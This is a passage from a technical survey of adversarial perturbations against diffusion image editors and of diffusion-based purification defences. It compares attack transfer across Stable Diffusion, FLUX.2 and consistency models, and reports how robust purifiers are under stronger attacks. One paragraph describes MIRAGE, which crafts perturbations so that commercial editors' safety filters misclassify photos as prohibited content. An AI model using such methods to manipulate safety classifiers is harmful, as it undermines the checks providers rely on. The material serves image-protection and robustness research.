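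The evidence from DeepFloyd IF is weaker. Stage I works on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Stage II enlarges a small image, and Xue and Chen perturbed only the large image, so the model still had a clean small copy to work from.

Perturbations of 16/255 slightly changed Guided Diffusion's edits but did not worsen their FID. The structural similarity between the edits and the original photographs, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.66 to 0.57. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

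### How far the encoder explains the difference

Xue and Chen attribute the weakness of latent models to the encoder. They cite earlier measurements in which the change in the encoder's compressed output was up to ten times as large as the change in the pixels. If an attacker changes a photograph by 0.1 and SDEdit then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the perturbation in a pixel-space model is a fifth as large as the noise. In a latent model whose encoder enlarges the perturbation tenfold, it is twice as large as the same amount of noise.

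Compression also helps the attacker, because many tiny changes to an image can add up to one large change in its compressed version. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image into 16,384 numbers, which gives the attacker 48 values to adjust for every compressed number.

Learning to remove Gaussian noise, the other half of Xue and Chen's explanation, can't be the whole reason pixel-space denoisers tolerate small perturbations. The image denoisers that Ning and colleagues attacked had also learned to remove Gaussian noise, yet small perturbations still reduced the quality of their output. However, those denoisers process the image only once, whereas a diffusion model has many further steps to repair the damage.

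The test also favours the pixel-space models. SDEdit adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, which is almost the same procedure as purification, so a pixel-space perturbation has to survive that process to spoil the edit. An editor that didn't add noise to the photograph might be easier to attack.

*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (2024) disputes the claim that pixel-space models resist adversarial attacks. Its attack, AtkPDM, disrupts the U-Net's internal features instead of raising the denoising loss, and uses a further optimization to keep the perturbed photograph looking natural. The paper reports that this disrupts SDEdit on pixel-space models. If so, Xue and Chen's result holds for losses designed for latent models but not for attacks in general. A fair comparison of the two papers would need the same pixel budget, because a large enough change will spoil an edit on any model.

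Experiments on latent models also show that the choice of loss matters. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) attacks one component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time, looking for the perturbation that most changes that component's output. It measures harm by the drop in CLIP score, which is high when the edited image matches the prompt. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), attacking the encoder lowered the score by 0.9 and attacking the U-Net's convolutional blocks lowered it by 4.9, compared with 0.6 for random noise.

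This is consistent with the encoder explanation, because a perturbation aimed at the U-Net still passes through the encoder, which may enlarge it. But it shows that the encoder's output is not always the best target. The most plausible account is that the encoder enlarges small perturbations, and the denoising network determines which large perturbations do the most harm.

The result is consistent with the shared equation, which doesn't include the encoder. But it weakens the inference that models sharing a score also share weaknesses, because much of what makes Stable Diffusion easy to attack isn't part of the score.

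### Latent-model perturbations on a pixel-space model

Xue and Chen also tested direct transfer from latent to pixel-space models with PDM-Pure, a tool for removing protection. It shrinks the protected photograph, runs SDEdit on it with stage II of DeepFloyd IF, and enlarges the result. The output would be damaged if the perturbation disrupted the pixel-space model too; otherwise, it is a clean photograph that someone can then edit with Stable Diffusion.

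The perturbations did not carry over from latent to pixel-space diffusion models. With a budget of 16/255, AdvDM raised the FID of Stable Diffusion's edits from 166 to 297. Cleaning the images first with PDM-Pure, which uses a pixel-space model, brought it down to 161. When Xue and Chen cleaned them with a latent model instead, the FID stayed at 300. They attribute this to perturbations transferring well between latent models, so the perturbation also disrupts the model that is supposed to remove it.

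Two other results suggest that PDM-Pure's resizing of the image is not the main reason it removes perturbations, although resizing alone could destroy them. Cropping and resizing alone left the FID of AdvDM's images at 210. GrIDPure, an earlier tool that runs Guided Diffusion on overlapping patches without shrinking the image, reduced the FID of PhotoGuard's images from 375 to 220, while cropping and resizing reduced it only to 295.

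This failure of direct transfer is less surprising than the failure of the method. An attacker who computes gradients through an encoder will favour patterns that the encoder amplifies, and a pixel-space model need not be sensitive to those patterns. The failure of direct transfer also harms photograph owners more, because a stranger needs only one robust model to remove the perturbation from a picture, and can then use the picture in all the other models.

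### From one version of Stable Diffusion to another

Perturbations often transfer directly between models in the Stable Diffusion family. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* computes perturbations on the U-Net of each of four models and reuses them unchanged on the others. The table shows how much the CLIP score fell, so higher numbers mean more harm.

| Perturbation made on | Used on 1.4 | Used on 1.5 | Used on 2.1 | Used on InstructPix2Pix |
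|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did 88 percent as much harm to version 2.1 as perturbations made on 2.1 itself. Perturbations made on 2.1 did only 16 percent as much harm to 1.5 as those made on 1.5, little more than random noise did. InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to follow editing instructions, was a poor surrogate and a difficult target.

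The paper concludes that version 2.1 inherited the defects of the earlier versions and added new ones. It is unlikely to have inherited them through the U-Net's weights, because Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch. But the versions were trained on similar images and apparently use the same encoder.

### Smoother surrogates

Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, offer a different explanation for the lopsided result: version 2.1 is a bad surrogate because its loss is not smooth. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. The straight-line estimate of what a perturbation $\delta$ will do, based on the gradient $g$, then has a limited error:

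$$\left|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^\top\delta\,\right|\le\tfrac12\,\beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The condition for direct transfer, that the surrogate's and target's gradients point in similar directions, relies on this estimate. If $\beta$ is large, a gradient soon becomes inaccurate as the attacker moves away from the original photograph. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem about classifiers in which a smaller $\beta$ raises the guaranteed minimum transfer rate. The theorem uses the worst gradient alignment over all images, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

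They treat the network at each noise level as a separate surrogate. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the denoising loss has smaller gradients at higher noise levels, which they take as a sign of smoothness. They therefore restricted AdvDM to steps 800 to 900 of 1,000, where the noise is strong. The table gives the FID of the edited images.

| Perturbation made on | Attack | 1.4 | 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
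|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 164 | 196 | 130 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AdvDM, all noise levels | 167 | 214 | 180 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AdvDM, high noise only | 203 | 252 | 189 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Encoder | 182 | 233 | 156 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AdvDM, all noise levels | 168 | 206 | 158 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AdvDM, high noise only | 167 | 202 | 161 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Encoder | 182 | 231 | 159 |

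Perturbations made on version 1.4 at high noise did more harm to version 2.1 than perturbations made on version 2.1 itself. So an attacker with full access to the target can do better by using a different model, at least with this loss. The restricted attack was faster and did more harm, raising the FID of version 1.4 to 203 with 40 updates, while ordinary AdvDM reached only 174 with 1,000.

Smoothness may not be the cause. The photograph makes up only a small part of the input at high noise levels, so the gradient with respect to the photograph shrinks there whatever the network does. High noise levels also determine the coarse shapes in an image, and a perturbation that changes those shapes will have an obvious effect on the edited picture. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when someone uses the protected photographs to teach the model a new word for their subject, with high-noise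 perturbations doing the least harm. The best surrogate therefore depends on what the stranger plans to do with the photograph, which the owner can't know.

### Evidence for the shared encoder

In the same table, the encoder attack did almost exactly the same harm whether Chen and colleagues computed it on version 1.4 or 2.1, even though version 2.1 was a poor surrogate for denoising attacks. A shared encoder and U-Nets that respond differently would explain both results. Related work on recovering the starting noise of a finished image also suggests that recovery with a different model works better when the two models' autoencoders are similar.

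With other losses, the lopsided pattern disappears. Zheng and colleagues train the perturbation towards a fixed, chaotic pattern $\mathcal{T}$ instead of simply raising the denoising loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left\|s_\theta(z_t,t)-\mathcal{T}\right\|_2^2+\alpha\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{T}\right\|_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed photograph with noise added, $s_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\alpha$ is the weight of an encoder term. Perturbations of at most 4/255 made on version 1.4 reduced the similarity between version 1.4's edits and the originals from 92 to 67 out of 100, and those made on version 2.1 reduced it to 66. Perturbations transferred just as fully from 1.4 to 2.1. Leaving out the encoder term weakened the attack but did not make it less transferable.

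A fixed target may help because every surrogate then pushes the photograph towards the same result. An attack that only raises the loss can move it in any harmful direction, and that direction may differ between networks. This would also explain why the encoder attack, which has its own fixed target, transfers so reliably.

Zheng and colleagues find a further advantage when someone fine-tunes a model on several protected photographs. They suggest that the model learns to correct the error the perturbations cause, then applies the same correction where it isn't needed, which puts a chaotic pattern into its new images. If all the photographs carry the same error, the model learns one strong correction instead of many conflicting ones. The evidence is a negative correlation (cosine −0.30) between the model's errors on protected photographs before fine-tuning and its errors on clean ones afterward.

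Perturbations also transferred well under fine-tuning in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, which attacks the middle layers of the U-Net. Perturbations made on version 2.1 worsened the image quality of version 1.5 about 70 percent as much as perturbations made on 1.5 itself. Perturbations made on 1.5 worked slightly better against 2.1 than those made on 2.1.

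### InstructPix2Pix is not immune

Transfer to InstructPix2Pix looks poor partly because it is measured by CLIP score. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, high-noise perturbations made on version 1.4 raised InstructPix2Pix's FID from 130 to 189, a larger increase than for version 1.4 itself, but lowered its CLIP score by only 0.6. The edits still matched the prompt fairly well but no longer resembled the original photographs, and in one example a cake turned into a head.

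Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, also report clear transfer to InstructPix2Pix. They compute a single pattern that protects any photograph it is added to. The pattern makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 respond as though the photograph showed something else, such as a tiger. They adjust the pattern so that the layers linking the picture to the prompt respond more as they do to a Stable Diffusion picture of the substitute, and less as they do to the original photograph.

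With a budget of 10/255, the similarity between the original and edited images fell as follows.

| Model | No protection | Universal pattern made on 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.743 | 0.675 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.616 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.810 | 0.729 |

The drop was at least as large on InstructPix2Pix as on the model used to make the pattern. In a test on real photographs, Lee and colleagues found that PhotoGuard's encoder attack also transferred well to InstructPix2Pix, reducing similarity from 0.803 to 0.700 at a budget of 16/255. A similarity measure is more relevant than agreement with the prompt for an owner who wants to stop strangers from reusing a recognisable face.

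These successes don't show whether perturbed images transfer because the models share an encoder or because they share a score. The models have the same encoder, but they also have similar training data and U-Nets. A better test would use a model that differs in one of these respects, such as one of the newer flow-matching editors.

### Flow-matching editors

There is only limited evidence that perturbations transfer directly from older models to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, a Transformer and a new encoder. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* shows some images in which perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 distort the faces and paintings that Stable Diffusion 3 generates, but describes these results as not yet conclusive. Nasery and colleagues note that TDAE, a method designed to transfer between models, transferred only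 weakly from InstructPix2Pix to Stable Diffusion 3 in its original tests.

Method transfer is easier to establish. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) reran several attacks on two flow-matching editors, FLUX.2 (32 billion parameters) and FIBO-Edit (8 billion). PhotoGuard moves the photograph's encoding towards that of an uninformative picture, while EditShield moves it away from the original encoding. The researchers computed both attacks on each editor's own encoder. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded across 300 varied tasks, as judged by a language model that can read images. Each figure is for the limit on perturbation size that gave the best trade-off between protection and visible damage.

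| Protection | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 10% at 16/255 | 33% at 32/255 |
| EditShield | 11% at 8/255 | 19% at 32/255 |
| VETO | 3% at 4/255 | 13% at 8/255 |

The encoder attacks therefore still work on FLUX.2, despite its different training objective and network. They are much weaker on FIBO-Edit, so having an encoder does not by itself make a model easy to attack. In another set of tasks, human judges accepted 73 percent of FIBO-Edit's results after PhotoGuard's attack, compared with 80 percent without protection, even with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

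VETO attacks the way these editors copy details from the photograph. Both process patches of the photograph and of the new image together, and attention weights determine how much each patch takes from the others. VETO looks for a perturbation that maximises the entropy of these weights between the two images. If a patch gives a total weight $m$ to the other image, spread over its patches with proportions $q$, its contribution is

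$$-\sum_j m q_j\log(m q_j) = -m\log m + m\,H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the proportions. The attack thus rewards weights that spread evenly over the whole picture, so that the editor can't pick out a face or an object. An alternative that simply reduced the total weight allowed more edits to succeed on both editors.

Grebe and colleagues also tested direct transfer by computing perturbations on a compressed, 4-bit version of FLUX.2, with a budget of 4/255, and trying the same perturbed images on four related models. The table shows the share of successful edits.

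| Model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit FLUX.2, used to make the perturbations | 81% | 3% |
| Full-precision FLUX.2 | 77% | 6% |
| Turbo, distilled for faster generation | 77% | 4% |
| Version fine-tuned for a painting style | 67% | 1% |
| Klein, with 4 billion parameters | 70% | 4% |

The perturbations worked about as well on the distilled Turbo model as on the original, so distillation didn't remove the weakness. Transfer to Klein is more impressive because Klein isn't derived directly from the larger model. But the FLUX.2 models use the same autoencoder, so this result is also compatible with the view that shared components matter most.

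Grebe and colleagues optimised one perturbation on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together to protect a photograph against both. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, only 2 percent of FLUX.2's edits and 8 percent of FIBO-Edit's succeeded. A single perturbation can therefore protect a photograph against unrelated models, provided that the weights of all of them are available. Ordinary changes such as cropping or JPEG compression can substantially weaken the protection, and the purification method GrIDPure remains a serious problem even for perturbations trained to survive such changes.

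### Commercial editors

To protect an image from a commercial editor, its owner has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model. Nasery and colleagues used Klein, which they ran locally, as the surrogate for three methods: PhotoGuard, TDAE and BlurGuard, which shapes the perturbation to make it more robust and transferable. They then sent the perturbed images to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. The test used 148 photographs in all, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Protection rates were low for every method on every editor, even though the same images disrupted Klein.

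Klein is a much better surrogate than Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it is a recent and capable editor. Its failure as a surrogate suggests that using a newer one isn't enough, although the companies may also process the images before editing them.

Nasery and colleagues' own method, MIRAGE, avoids the problem by attacking the safety filter instead of the generator. It makes a photograph resemble prohibited content to an ensemble of open image-recognition models, so that the commercial service refuses to edit it. This worked in more than 88 percent of cases. The perturbation transfers between classifiers and would not affect an editor without a filter.

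### What to expect of consistency models

Latent consistency models distilled from Stable Diffusion reuse its encoder, so they are a natural next target. *VOID* tests this kind of target. The choice of attack determines what such a test can show.

An encoder attack should work on a latent consistency model whichever view is right. The encoder produces the wrong compressed picture before the consistency model runs, so even a faithful edit of that picture gives the wrong result. The attack's success would therefore not show whether the two models share weaknesses in their scores.

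A denoising attack is more informative. If the shared score matters most, a perturbation that causes errors in the diffusion model's network should also cause errors in the consistency model, after allowing for the predictable effect of the sampler. If objectives and samplers matter most, the perturbation should lose much more of its effect than the ideal score predicts. In the earlier Gaussian example, a one-step consistency model kept more than twice as much of a perturbation as the reverse SDE, so edits with a one-step model might be easier to disrupt than edits with a random sampler. The result for FLUX.2 Turbo supports transfer, but Turbo is a distilled flow-matching model and may not be a consistency model.

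If shared components matter most, perturbations made using Stable Diffusion 1.5 should work on a consistency model with the same encoder and fail on one with a different encoder, even if both consistency models learned from the same photographs.

Pixel-space consistency models would provide the best test of Xue and Chen's explanation. Without an encoder to enlarge the perturbation, they should resist the usual attacks as Guided Diffusion does. But a one-step model has no later steps to correct an error, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the finished image in a single pass. If an attack within 16/255 ruined the model's edits, much of the robustness that Xue and Chen attribute to working in pixel space would be due to the many-step sampler.

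## Whether purification defences, and attacks on them, carry over

Purification transfers well as a method. Researchers have rebuilt it with consistency models and flow matching, and the new versions generally protect a classifier at least as well as the diffusion models they replace. Attack methods also work when the attacker reruns them against a new purifier. It is harder to tell whether an image perturbed to defeat one purifier also defeats another, because most purifiers draw fresh noise on every run, and a perturbation that works once may fail against the same purifier the next time.

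### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, the 2022 defence by Nie, Guo and colleagues, adds noise to each picture and then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. For CIFAR-10 pictures and an attack budget of 8/255, it adds noise up to a tenth of the way through the noise schedule, or 100 of DDPM's 1,000 steps. The signal coefficient at that point is about 0.90, which corresponds to an NCSN noise level of 0.34 for pixel values from −1 to 1.

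The theoretical argument for DiffPure is that noise makes clean and attacked pictures more alike. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be their distributions after the forward SDE has run for time $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\right\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence cannot increase. With enough noise, attacked and clean images give the sampler almost the same input.

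At the noise level DiffPure uses, however, the noised clean and adversarial pictures are still far apart. A perturbation that uses the full budget has a length of about 3.5, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Bringing the divergence for a single picture down to 1 would take a noise level of around 2.5, which would also hide the picture. The argument therefore explains why more noise helps, but not why the moderate amount DiffPure uses is enough.

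Purification replaces an attacked picture with a similar one rather than recovering the original, and the defence works if the classifier gives the new picture the right label. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were an average distance of 1.1 from the clean originals before purification with DDPM and 3.6 afterwards.

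*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a purifier fine-tuned on attacked images, found that adding more noise steadily lowered DiffPure's accuracy on clean images but raised its accuracy under attack. *DiffAttack* found that a moderate amount of noise gave the best accuracy even under attack, because a classifier that fails on clean images also fails on perturbed ones.

### A one-step purifier with a guarantee

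A technique called randomized smoothing can prove that no small perturbation will change a classifier's answer. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

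$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.64. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 3/255.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so purifying each copy first helps. But estimating the probabilities takes around 10,000 copies per picture, which makes a many-step sampler very slow. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) needed 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet picture with DensePure, a many-step purifier. A DDPM network's one-step estimate is much faster but, as in the example with 1 and −1, may not resemble any real image.

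In *Consistency Purification*, Li and colleagues used a consistency model instead. The noisy copy has the form $x+\sigma z$ that the model was trained on, so they passed it to the network at the nearest trained noise level. They also fine-tuned the model to keep the purified picture perceptually close to the original, since training for generation doesn't guarantee that. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

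| Purifier | Network passes | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, one-step estimate | One | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 29.6% |
| EDM, one-step estimate | One | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| EDM, probability flow ODE | Several | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | One | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | One | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% |

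The consistency model was distilled from EDM, and before fine-tuning it performed almost exactly like EDM's ODE sampler. Their results on 500 test pictures differed by at most four pictures at any radius. This agreement matches the prediction from the Gaussian example. The evidence from ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels is weaker because the test used only 100 pictures. At a radius of 0.15, certified accuracy was 32 percent with the one-step DDPM and 35 percent with the fine-tuned consistency model.

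Lei and colleagues apply the idea behind consistency models to the classifier itself. They train a network to give similar internal representations to neighbouring points on an ODE trajectory, then fine-tune it on labels, so it classifies a noisy image in one pass without first denoising it. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier diffusion-based methods, with about 1/85 of the computation.

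The formula for the radius contains only label probabilities, so the guarantee holds for a purifier from any family, but it covers only the majority vote over thousands of noisy copies. A purifier that cleans each picture once has no guarantee, so researchers can judge it only by attacking it.

### Why early robustness figures were too high

An attack that uses full knowledge of DiffPure needs the gradient of the classifier's error through about 100 sampling steps. As with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, computing this takes a lot of memory, and the fresh noise makes the gradient vary from run to run. The gradient can also shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large over so many layers.

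Early evaluations used shortcuts such as BPDA, which runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation, without storing the steps. The gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Using this method with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, the paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.6 percent on CIFAR-10, which is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

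Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients directly through the sampler. If the full sampler didn't fit in memory, they used one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They ran projected gradient descent with 200 updates, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs for each update. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent when the same attack used gradients from the adjoint method.

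They also reran the attack on other purifiers. ADP uses a score-based model with an NCSN-style sampler, and GDMP is a diffusion purifier that keeps its output close to the input. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Purifier | Generative model | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Score-based | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | Diffusion | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | Diffusion, guided | 75.6% | 24.1% |

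The stronger attack lowered scores by 33 to 52 points in every case, so neither family's earlier scores reflected a real advantage over the other. Accuracy under BPDA doesn't even rank the three purifiers correctly.

### The same attack on score-based and DDPM purifiers

*DiffAttack* saves memory by recomputation. It runs the purifier once, storing only the intermediate images, then works backwards through the steps, rebuilding each step's calculation and discarding it before moving on. Memory use stays almost constant, even for 1,000 steps.

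To keep the gradient from vanishing, the attack adds a loss at intermediate steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's error, $x_t$ is the picture as the purifier adds noise, $x'_t$ is the picture at the same noise level as the purifier removes it, and $d$ is the distance between them. $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ are weights. Maximising this loss pushes $x'_t$ away from $x_t$ at many noise levels, so the attack doesn't rely only on the classifier's error at the end of the calculation.

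The paper tests several attacks on a score-based purifier and a DDPM-based purifier, using the same classifier, CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Attack | Score-based purifier | DDPM-based purifier |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, queries only | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Square attack, queries only | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| BPDA | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | Not applicable |
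| DiffAttack | 46.9% | 54.7% |

Each weaker attack did about equally well on both purifiers, and DiffAttack was by far the strongest on both. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy on the score-based purifier was 71.9 percent under DiffAttack and 82.8 percent under the adjoint method. On the DDPM-based purifier, it was 63.3 percent under DiffAttack and 76.6 percent under BPDA. The attack method therefore transfers between the two types of purifier. On ImageNet, where the paper tested only the score-based purifier, accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 40.9 to 28.1 percent.

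The 8-point gap in DiffAttack's results doesn't show that DDPM purifiers are safer. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test set of only 128 images, so the gap could easily be chance. The two purifiers are also more similar than their names suggest, because the "score-based" one is DiffPure, which on CIFAR-10 solves DDPM's variance-preserving SDE. Lee and Kim's result for ADP is better evidence about NCSN-type models.

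### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and Wei tested what happens when the attacker knows the random noise the purifier will use. With a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86 percent on clean images. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 71.9 percent when each run drew new noise, and to 59.3 percent when gradients were averaged over several runs. When the attacker knew the noise in advance, accuracy fell to 23.7 percent. On ImageNet, under a BPDA attack with a budget of 4/255, knowing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7 to 29.5 percent.

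They computed perturbations for one fixed set of random numbers and tested them with a different set. Accuracy was 77.4 percent, so only about a seventh of the damage carried over between two runs of the same network. Perturbations computed for different random numbers had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. The direction found by averaging over runs had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the best direction for the noise actually used.

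Liu and Wei attribute the difference to gradient masking, meaning that the attacker's search fails even though a harmful perturbation exists. This somewhat understates the defence's robustness, because a perturbation that works only for one particular draw of noise does not help an attacker who must submit the picture before the noise is drawn. But better attacks have lowered accuracy without access to the noise, so some of the apparent robustness did come from failed searches.

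Randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used DiffHammer, an attack that concentrates on the random paths where a purifier is most vulnerable, and submitted each attacked picture ten times. With DiffPure as the defence, the classifier's average accuracy was 40.6 percent, but it classified only 17.7 percent of the pictures correctly all ten times. Almost none would have survived all ten if every picture had the same 41 percent chance of being classified correctly on each try, so some pictures are evidently hard to attack whatever the noise.

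The table lists results for DiffPure, or a DDPM version of it, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The studies used different images and settings, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure paper | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Direct gradients, average of 20 runs | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | Extra losses at intermediate steps | 46.9% |
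| *ADBM* | Full gradients, averaged over runs | 45.8% |
| Collaert and colleagues | DiffHammer, average submission | 40.6% |
| Collaert and colleagues | DiffHammer, best of ten submissions | 17.7% |
| Liu and Wei | Attacker knows the noise | 23.7% |

Some robustness remains when the noise is fixed, because the purifier shrinks differences between its inputs. Liu and Wei added small random changes to a picture, purified each version with the same noise and measured how much of each change was left. They also attacked the purifiers while keeping the noise fixed.

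| Steps of noise added | Change left, DDPM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Change left, DDIM | Robust accuracy, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% | 28% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% | 24% | 15.6% |

Robust accuracy followed a single curve across samplers, rising as the purifier shrank random changes more. DDIM, which follows the ODE, preserved more of the change than DDPM at every setting. The Gaussian example predicts that DDIM would preserve more, although the gap here is smaller than the example's gap for coarse and fine detail. Liu and Wei explain that the purifier mostly preserves changes that lead to other realistic images and removes the rest. If it kept 5 percent of directions intact and erased the others, a random change would keep about 22 percent of its length with either sampler.

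A random sampler has a modest advantage when the attacker doesn't know the noise. In *ADBM*'s tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.8 percent with DDPM and 41.2 percent with DDIM. Purification with DDIM is only partly deterministic, because its first step still adds random noise.

### A purifier built with flow matching

Collaert and colleagues built two kinds of purifier with flow matching. The stochastic version works much like DiffPure: it mixes the picture with 15 percent noise, then uses a velocity network to move it back towards the data, adding some fresh noise before each step. Its published algorithm uses pixel values from 0 to 1, so 15 percent noise corresponds to an NCSN noise level of $0.15/0.85\approx0.18$, or 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is almost the same amount that DiffPure adds at the start.

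The deterministic version adds no noise. Collaert and colleagues trained it on pairs of attacked and clean pictures, so its velocity leads directly from one to the other:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_{\text{adv}}+t\,x_{\text{clean}},\qquad v=x_{\text{clean}}-x_{\text{adv}}$$

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for clean pictures, for pictures attacked without knowledge of the purifier, and under DiffHammer.

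| Purifier | Clean | Attacker unaware of purifier | DiffHammer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% |
| FlowPure, stochastic | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% |
| FlowPure, deterministic | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% |

Switching from diffusion to flow matching made little difference when the procedure stayed the same. The stochastic version's 2.5-point lead under DiffHammer is small, given that repeated runs on 512 images varied by about 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100 the two purifiers were nearly equal, at about 16 percent. They also used different networks. Both the defence and the attack therefore transfer to flow matching, as the conversion formulas suggest.

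The deterministic version's collapse suggests that removing randomness is risky, but this purifier also differs in other ways. It skips the initial noise, and it was trained to reverse attacks that didn't take the purifier into account. DiffHammer produces perturbations unlike those in its training. DDIM purification with known noise is a cleaner test of determinism, and Liu and Wei still found 10.9 percent there.

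### Searching for a clean picture

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, use a consistency model differently. Their method, CMAP, never adds noise to the incoming picture. It searches for starting noise from which the model generates something similar, on the assumption that the model can produce realistic pictures but not adversarial perturbations. For an incoming picture $\hat x$, CMAP adjusts several noise samples $z_1,\dots,z_K$ to minimise

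$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\|h(z_i)-\hat x\|_1-\alpha\,\text{SSIM}\big(h(z_i),\hat x\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

where $h$ is the consistency model, SSIM measures structural similarity, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises noise samples whose average or spread departs from that of ordinary starting noise. Without this penalty, a long search eventually reproduces the perturbation too. The classifier then labels all $K$ generated pictures and takes a vote.

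The search computes a gradient through the generator at each of 200 or more updates, which would be very slow with a many-step sampler. Even with a one-step model, CMAP takes longer than DiffPure. The table shows results for 500 images from each data set, with ImageNet-100 reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The attack is projected gradient descent, and the results are averaged over random runs.

| Data and budget | Purifier | Clean | Under attack | Seconds per picture |
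|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffPure | 90.3% | 48.3% | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CMAP | 88.7% | 74.6% | 35.4 |
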